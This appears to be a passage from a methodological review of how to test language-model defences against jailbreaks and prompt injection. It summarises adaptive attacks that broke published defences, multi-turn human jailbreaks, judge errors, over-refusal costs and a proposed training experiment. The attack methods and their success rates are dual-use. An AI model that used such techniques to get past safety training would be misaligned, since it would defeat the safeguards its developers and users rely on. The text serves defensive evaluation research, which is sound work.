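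Multi-turn conversations need their own test. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) tested four defences against six automated attacks and against expert humans, who could hold a conversation with the model. The human success rates were between 19% and 65% higher than those of the automated attacks combined. Automated multi-turn attackers have since become available, and one, X-Teaming, still broke many of the models hardened with ReSI and Self-RedTeam.

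### Attacks on the finished model

A held-out attack is still generic if nobody designed it with the defence in mind. In *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, Carlini compares weak defences to a cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number. Whenever someone breaks the cipher, the defender can pick a new shift, which stops the previous attack without making the cipher more secure. He therefore recommends specifying a defence completely before trying to break it.

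Research on image classifiers provides plenty of evidence for this advice. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramer, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 published defences, even though the original evaluators had tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have broken all of them.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found much the same with language models. They attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using gradients, reinforcement learning, a genetic search guided by a language model, and human attackers. For each defence, they chose the method that seemed most likely to work, and they assumed the attacker had plenty of computing power. Their success rate was above 90% against most of the defences, although the originally reported rates were near zero for the majority. The lowest rate was 71%,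 against a detector called PIGuard. Against another defence, MELON, the rate was 76%, rising to 95% when the attacker was told how MELON worked.

Three of the 12 defences train the model on attacks, which makes them the closest to hardening. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning succeeded in every case tested against Circuit Breakers, on HarmBench, and against StruQ. MetaSecAlign let through 2% of a benchmark's fixed attacks but 96% of those found by an adaptive search. Nasr and colleagues conclude that training on a fixed set of attacks doesn't generalise. They add that the only adversarial training known to give meaningful robustness optimises its attacks inside the training loop, and that this robustness covers only the kinds of attack used there.

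That conclusion only slightly favours training the attacker and defender together, because one of the broken defences, Data Sentinel, is a detector already trained with a worst-case objective. But the 12 defences don't include any joint-training systems or any model trained under a limit on expected cost, so their failure doesn't establish how well such models would do.

The paper by Nasr and colleagues later appeared in the programme of USENIX Security 2026, a major security conference, and nobody seems to have published a rebuttal. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) similarly reports that attackers who could adapt over repeated attempts defeated Llama Guard 3 and SafeHarbor, two defences that don't change during an attack.

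*Defense-as-Skill* (2026) reports more encouraging results for a guard for AI agents. It reruns the original attacker against the finished guard, with the same attack families, settings and budget. Attack success fell in all six risk areas, but very unevenly. It dropped from 43.3% to 8.3% for attacks on privacy and data flow, but only from 53.3% to 43.3% in the most difficult area. A defence can therefore retain some of its gains under adaptive testing.

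It is less clear whether people or programs make better attackers, so a thorough test would use both. On a selected subset of their tests, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the more than 500 entrants in a contest collectively succeeded every time. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite result. Its program found 47 vulnerabilities in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, while manual experts found 12 with the same number of queries. Much of the difference is probably because a large crowd can try far more ideas than a team with a query limit.

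### Equal budgets before and after

Mia and colleagues recommend measuring how much security a defence adds beyond the model's existing alignment. That requires attacking the original and hardened models with equal effort. The attacker should start afresh on each model and use the same number of queries, conversation turns and sampled answers for both. Reusing prompts optimised against the original model would make the hardened one look more secure than it is, because the attack would not be fitted to its own weaknesses.

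The comparison should include sending the same unmodified requests repeatedly. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat and sampled 50 answers to each at a high temperature (a setting that makes sampling more random). For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was judged harmful. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier comparison reached 88% on the same model, under a slightly different judge. Temperature also has to stay fixed. When *MixAT* tested its hardened Llama 3 model at higher temperatures, the average success rate barely changed, but the chance of getting at least one harmful answer in ten attempts increased.

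### What a clean test can prove

Suppose a hardened model withstands 300 independent attacks. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of that happening is

(1 − p)^300

which equals 5% when p is about 1%. With any higher failure rate, a clean result would be less likely than that, so the test bounds the failure rate at about 1% with 95% confidence. For n trials without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/n.

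Many published tests are much smaller. *AnchorRep* (2026), which presents a defence based on a model's internal representations, reports no successes in 25 attempts with GCG suffixes optimised on other models. That result is consistent with the defence failing in up to 11% of attempts. An attacker who keeps trying can exploit even a 1% failure rate. Lowering the upper bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials with no successful attacks.

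The trials must also be independent. Ten answers to each of 30 requests make 300 answers, but if answers to the same request always have the same outcome, there are only 30 independent trials and the bound is 9.5%. With an adaptive attacker, it is safer to count one complete search on one request as a trial. If no search succeeds, the bound applies to the share of requests on which this attacker can succeed with this budget.

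More importantly, the bound applies only to the source of attacks used in the test. For example, 300 failed GCG runs on Llama 3.1 8B would have given a bound of 1% for GCG, but they would not have measured the risk from AutoDAN, which succeeded on most of the requests in the tests by Mia and colleagues.

### A judge that did not train the model

Over thousands of training attempts, a model can find answers that its cost model wrongly scores as safe. If the same cost model scores the final test, those answers count as successes for the defence. *Peer Pressure* (2026), which trains populations of attackers and defenders, avoids this by using HarmBench's classifier for training and WildGuard for evaluation.

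A different judge can still be inaccurate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 answers, from four models under attack, that an automated judge had scored as harmful. People rated only 1,437 of them (22%) as harmful. On a balanced subset, four other judges did little better than chance, and combining several judges didn't solve the problem because they often made the same mistakes.

These figures are worse than a judge's ordinary error rate, because the sample leaves out answers the first judge scored as safe, including most plain refusals. The sample also includes an attack that tries up to 10,000 times per request, which gives a judge many chances to raise a false alarm. But answers like these determine an attack success rate. In one comparison, the attack that appeared most successful became the least successful once the analysis corrected for false alarms. The audit did not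 cover hardened models, whose answers may be even harder to judge. Circuit Breakers, for example, trains a model to produce garbled text when it encounters unsafe content.

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of such errors on a test with one attempt per request:

measured rate = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it flags as harmful. Suppose TPR is 90% and FPR is 10%. If hardening lowers the true rate from 40% to 5%, the measured rate falls from 42% to 14%, which makes the improvement look smaller than it is. Now suppose hardening leaves the true rate at 40% but changes the style of the answers so that the judge catches only half of the harmful ones. The measured rate still falls from 42% to 26%.

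The tester can correct for the judge's errors by having people label a sample of answers from each model under each type of attack, including answers the judge marked as safe. The tester can then estimate both error rates separately for the original and hardened models, and solve the formula for α. Comparing several judges takes less work and shows how much the results depend on the choice of judge. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), the success rate against the undefended model was 96.0% with one judge and 78.0% with another, while the rates against the defended model were 1.5% and 2.0%. Attack success fell sharply with both judges, but the drop was 94.5 percentage points with the first and 76.0 with the second.

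### What hardening costs

XSTest, the usual test of over-refusal, has 250 harmless requests. On Qwen2.5 14B, training with *MixAT* reduced the share of requests that attacks could break from 100% to 15%, but it also reduced the share of XSTest requests that the model answered from 99.2% to 40.4%. Testing only on a simpler set of 40 harmless questions would have missed most of this over-refusal, because the model still answered 90% of them.

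Larger and harder sets now exist, including PHTest, OR-Bench-Hard-1K and FalseReject. *AnchorRep* used 500 FalseReject prompts that did not overlap with its training data.

| Model | Refused before the defence | Refused after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 39.6% | 35.2% |
| Mistral | 18.0% | 10.0% |
| Vicuna | 23.6% | 36.4% |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 34.6% | 35.6% |
| Phi-3 | 29.6% | 24.6% |

The undefended models already refused between a fifth and two fifths of these harmless prompts, so a refusal rate measured only after hardening would be hard to interpret. The same defence also made some models refuse less often and Vicuna refuse much more often.

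*Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) combines a safety score and an over-refusal score into one weighted average. The average makes methods easier to rank, but a gain in safety can hide a loss of helpfulness, so developers should report both scores.

Lost capability can also be easy to miss. *MixAT* lowered Qwen2.5 14B's knowledge score on MMLU only from 77.7% to 75.6%, but its conversation score on MT-Bench fell from 85.3% to 62.3%. The losses can be even larger for agents, which must complete a series of actions. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) found that undefended agents completed 50.5% to 86.6% of their tasks, while agents trained to resist attacks completed 1.0% to 80.4%. The share of valid first actions fell from about 97% to between 22.7% and 53.6% after this training.

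The extra compute needed for hardening depends mostly on the attack. Hardening Qwen2.5 14B cost about $30 with *MixAT*'s standard method and $243 with a small share of GCG prompts added. Developers pay this once, whereas defences that run alongside a model add computation to every answer. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 such defences on six open models. The strongest, Self-Defend, reduced the share of unsafe requests that Mistral 7B accepted from 28% to 1%, but it could make Gemma 2 9B refuse more than half of XSTest's harmless requests. SmoothLLM, which runs the model repeatedly on altered copies of the prompt, added the most computation. Developers should therefore compare hardening with an external filter that needs little compute, as well as with no defence.

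### Measured cost beside the limit

A constrained method is meant to keep the expected cost at or below τ, which an attack success rate doesn't measure. In the worked example, a model that exactly meets its limit of −0.5 gives a full answer a quarter of the time, so an attacker who can sample ten answers has a 94% chance of getting at least one. Training met the limit the developer set, but that limit was too loose, and the success rate makes this look like a failure to enforce the constraint.

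Conversely, a model can break its limit even when the attack success rate is zero. This happens if every answer to an attacked prompt is a partial refusal with a cost of −0.2.

Developers should report the average cost on attacked prompts next to τ, separately for each attack family. This average must come from the training cost model, because τ is defined on that model's scale. Developers can then use the independent judge and human labels to check whether answers with a low cost are actually harmless.

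| Result | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| Cost is above τ on the training attacks | Training has not met the limit, perhaps because λ reached its cap |
| Cost is below τ on the training attacks but above it on unseen ones | The training attacker missed some tactics |
| Cost is below τ everywhere, but people find many harmful answers | The cost model is wrong about those answers |
| Cost is below τ and the scores are accurate, but repeated attempts still succeed | The limit is too loose |

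The average also needs a margin for sampling error. If a model in the worked example scores exactly −0.5 on 500 attacked prompts, with one answer to each, the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval is about −0.44. A developer would need a measured average of about −0.56 to show that the model meets the limit of −0.5. Han's experiment came close to this kind of reporting by giving the rate of harmful answers on new prompts beside the limit set in training.

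### A two-by-two experiment

Nobody seems to have tested whether a safety limit and an automated attacker do more together than separately. A fairly small experiment could test this by training four versions of one model from the same starting point, with the same prompts, reward model and cost model. Two versions would train under a limit on the cost of harmful prompts, with an adjustable λ, and the other two would train with a fixed weight on cost. In each pair, one version would train against an attacker that keeps learning, and the other would train on a fixed collection of harmful requests and old jailbreaks.

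The versions without a limit must still include the harm score in their training objective. If they maximised helpfulness alone, the experiment would measure the benefit of having any harm score at all, rather than the benefit of the limit. The versions without an attacker should get as many harmful prompts and as much compute as the others, or any difference could come from more training.

The versions being compared must also have equal over-refusal rates, because a model that refuses more will resist more attacks. One solution is to train each version at three different limits or fixed weights and compare models that refuse the same share of harmless requests. *MixAT* offers a way to fill in the points between these settings without further training. Multiplying the added LoRA weights by a factor below 1 weakens the hardening and restores some helpfulness.

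Testing would follow the same rules for all four versions:

- Fixed attacks would come from families that the training attacker never used, including optimised suffixes, translation and multi-turn conversation.
- A new attacker would train against each finished model with the same budget, and people who know how the model was hardened would also try to break it.
- A judge that played no part in training would score the answers, with human labels for a sample from every version.
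- XSTest, FalseReject and OR-Bench would measure over-refusal, with none of their prompts in the training data.

The result to look for is an interaction between the limit and the attacker. With invented figures, the share of requests broken might look like this:

| | No attacker in training | Attacker in training |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight on cost | 60% | 30% |
| Limit with adjustable λ | 50% | 12% |

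The limit lowers the failure rate by 10 points without an attacker and by 18 points with one, so combining the two adds 8 points to the limit's separate effect. Detecting this 8-point difference takes more requests than most studies use. If the four results are independent, its standard error is about 14 points with 40 test requests and 4 points with 500. Using the same requests for every version should reduce the error, but differences between training runs will increase it, so each setting needs at least three runs.

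That makes 36 training runs, which would take three to six days on four GPUs at the pace of Self-RedTeam's runs, although the adaptive attacks could easily take longer. If the fixed weight does as well as the adjustable λ at the same rate of over-refusal, most of the improvement comes from the attacker, and the multiplier is mainly a convenient way to choose a weight. If the limit helps more when the attacker keeps changing, that would be the first direct evidence for combining the limit with a changing attacker.
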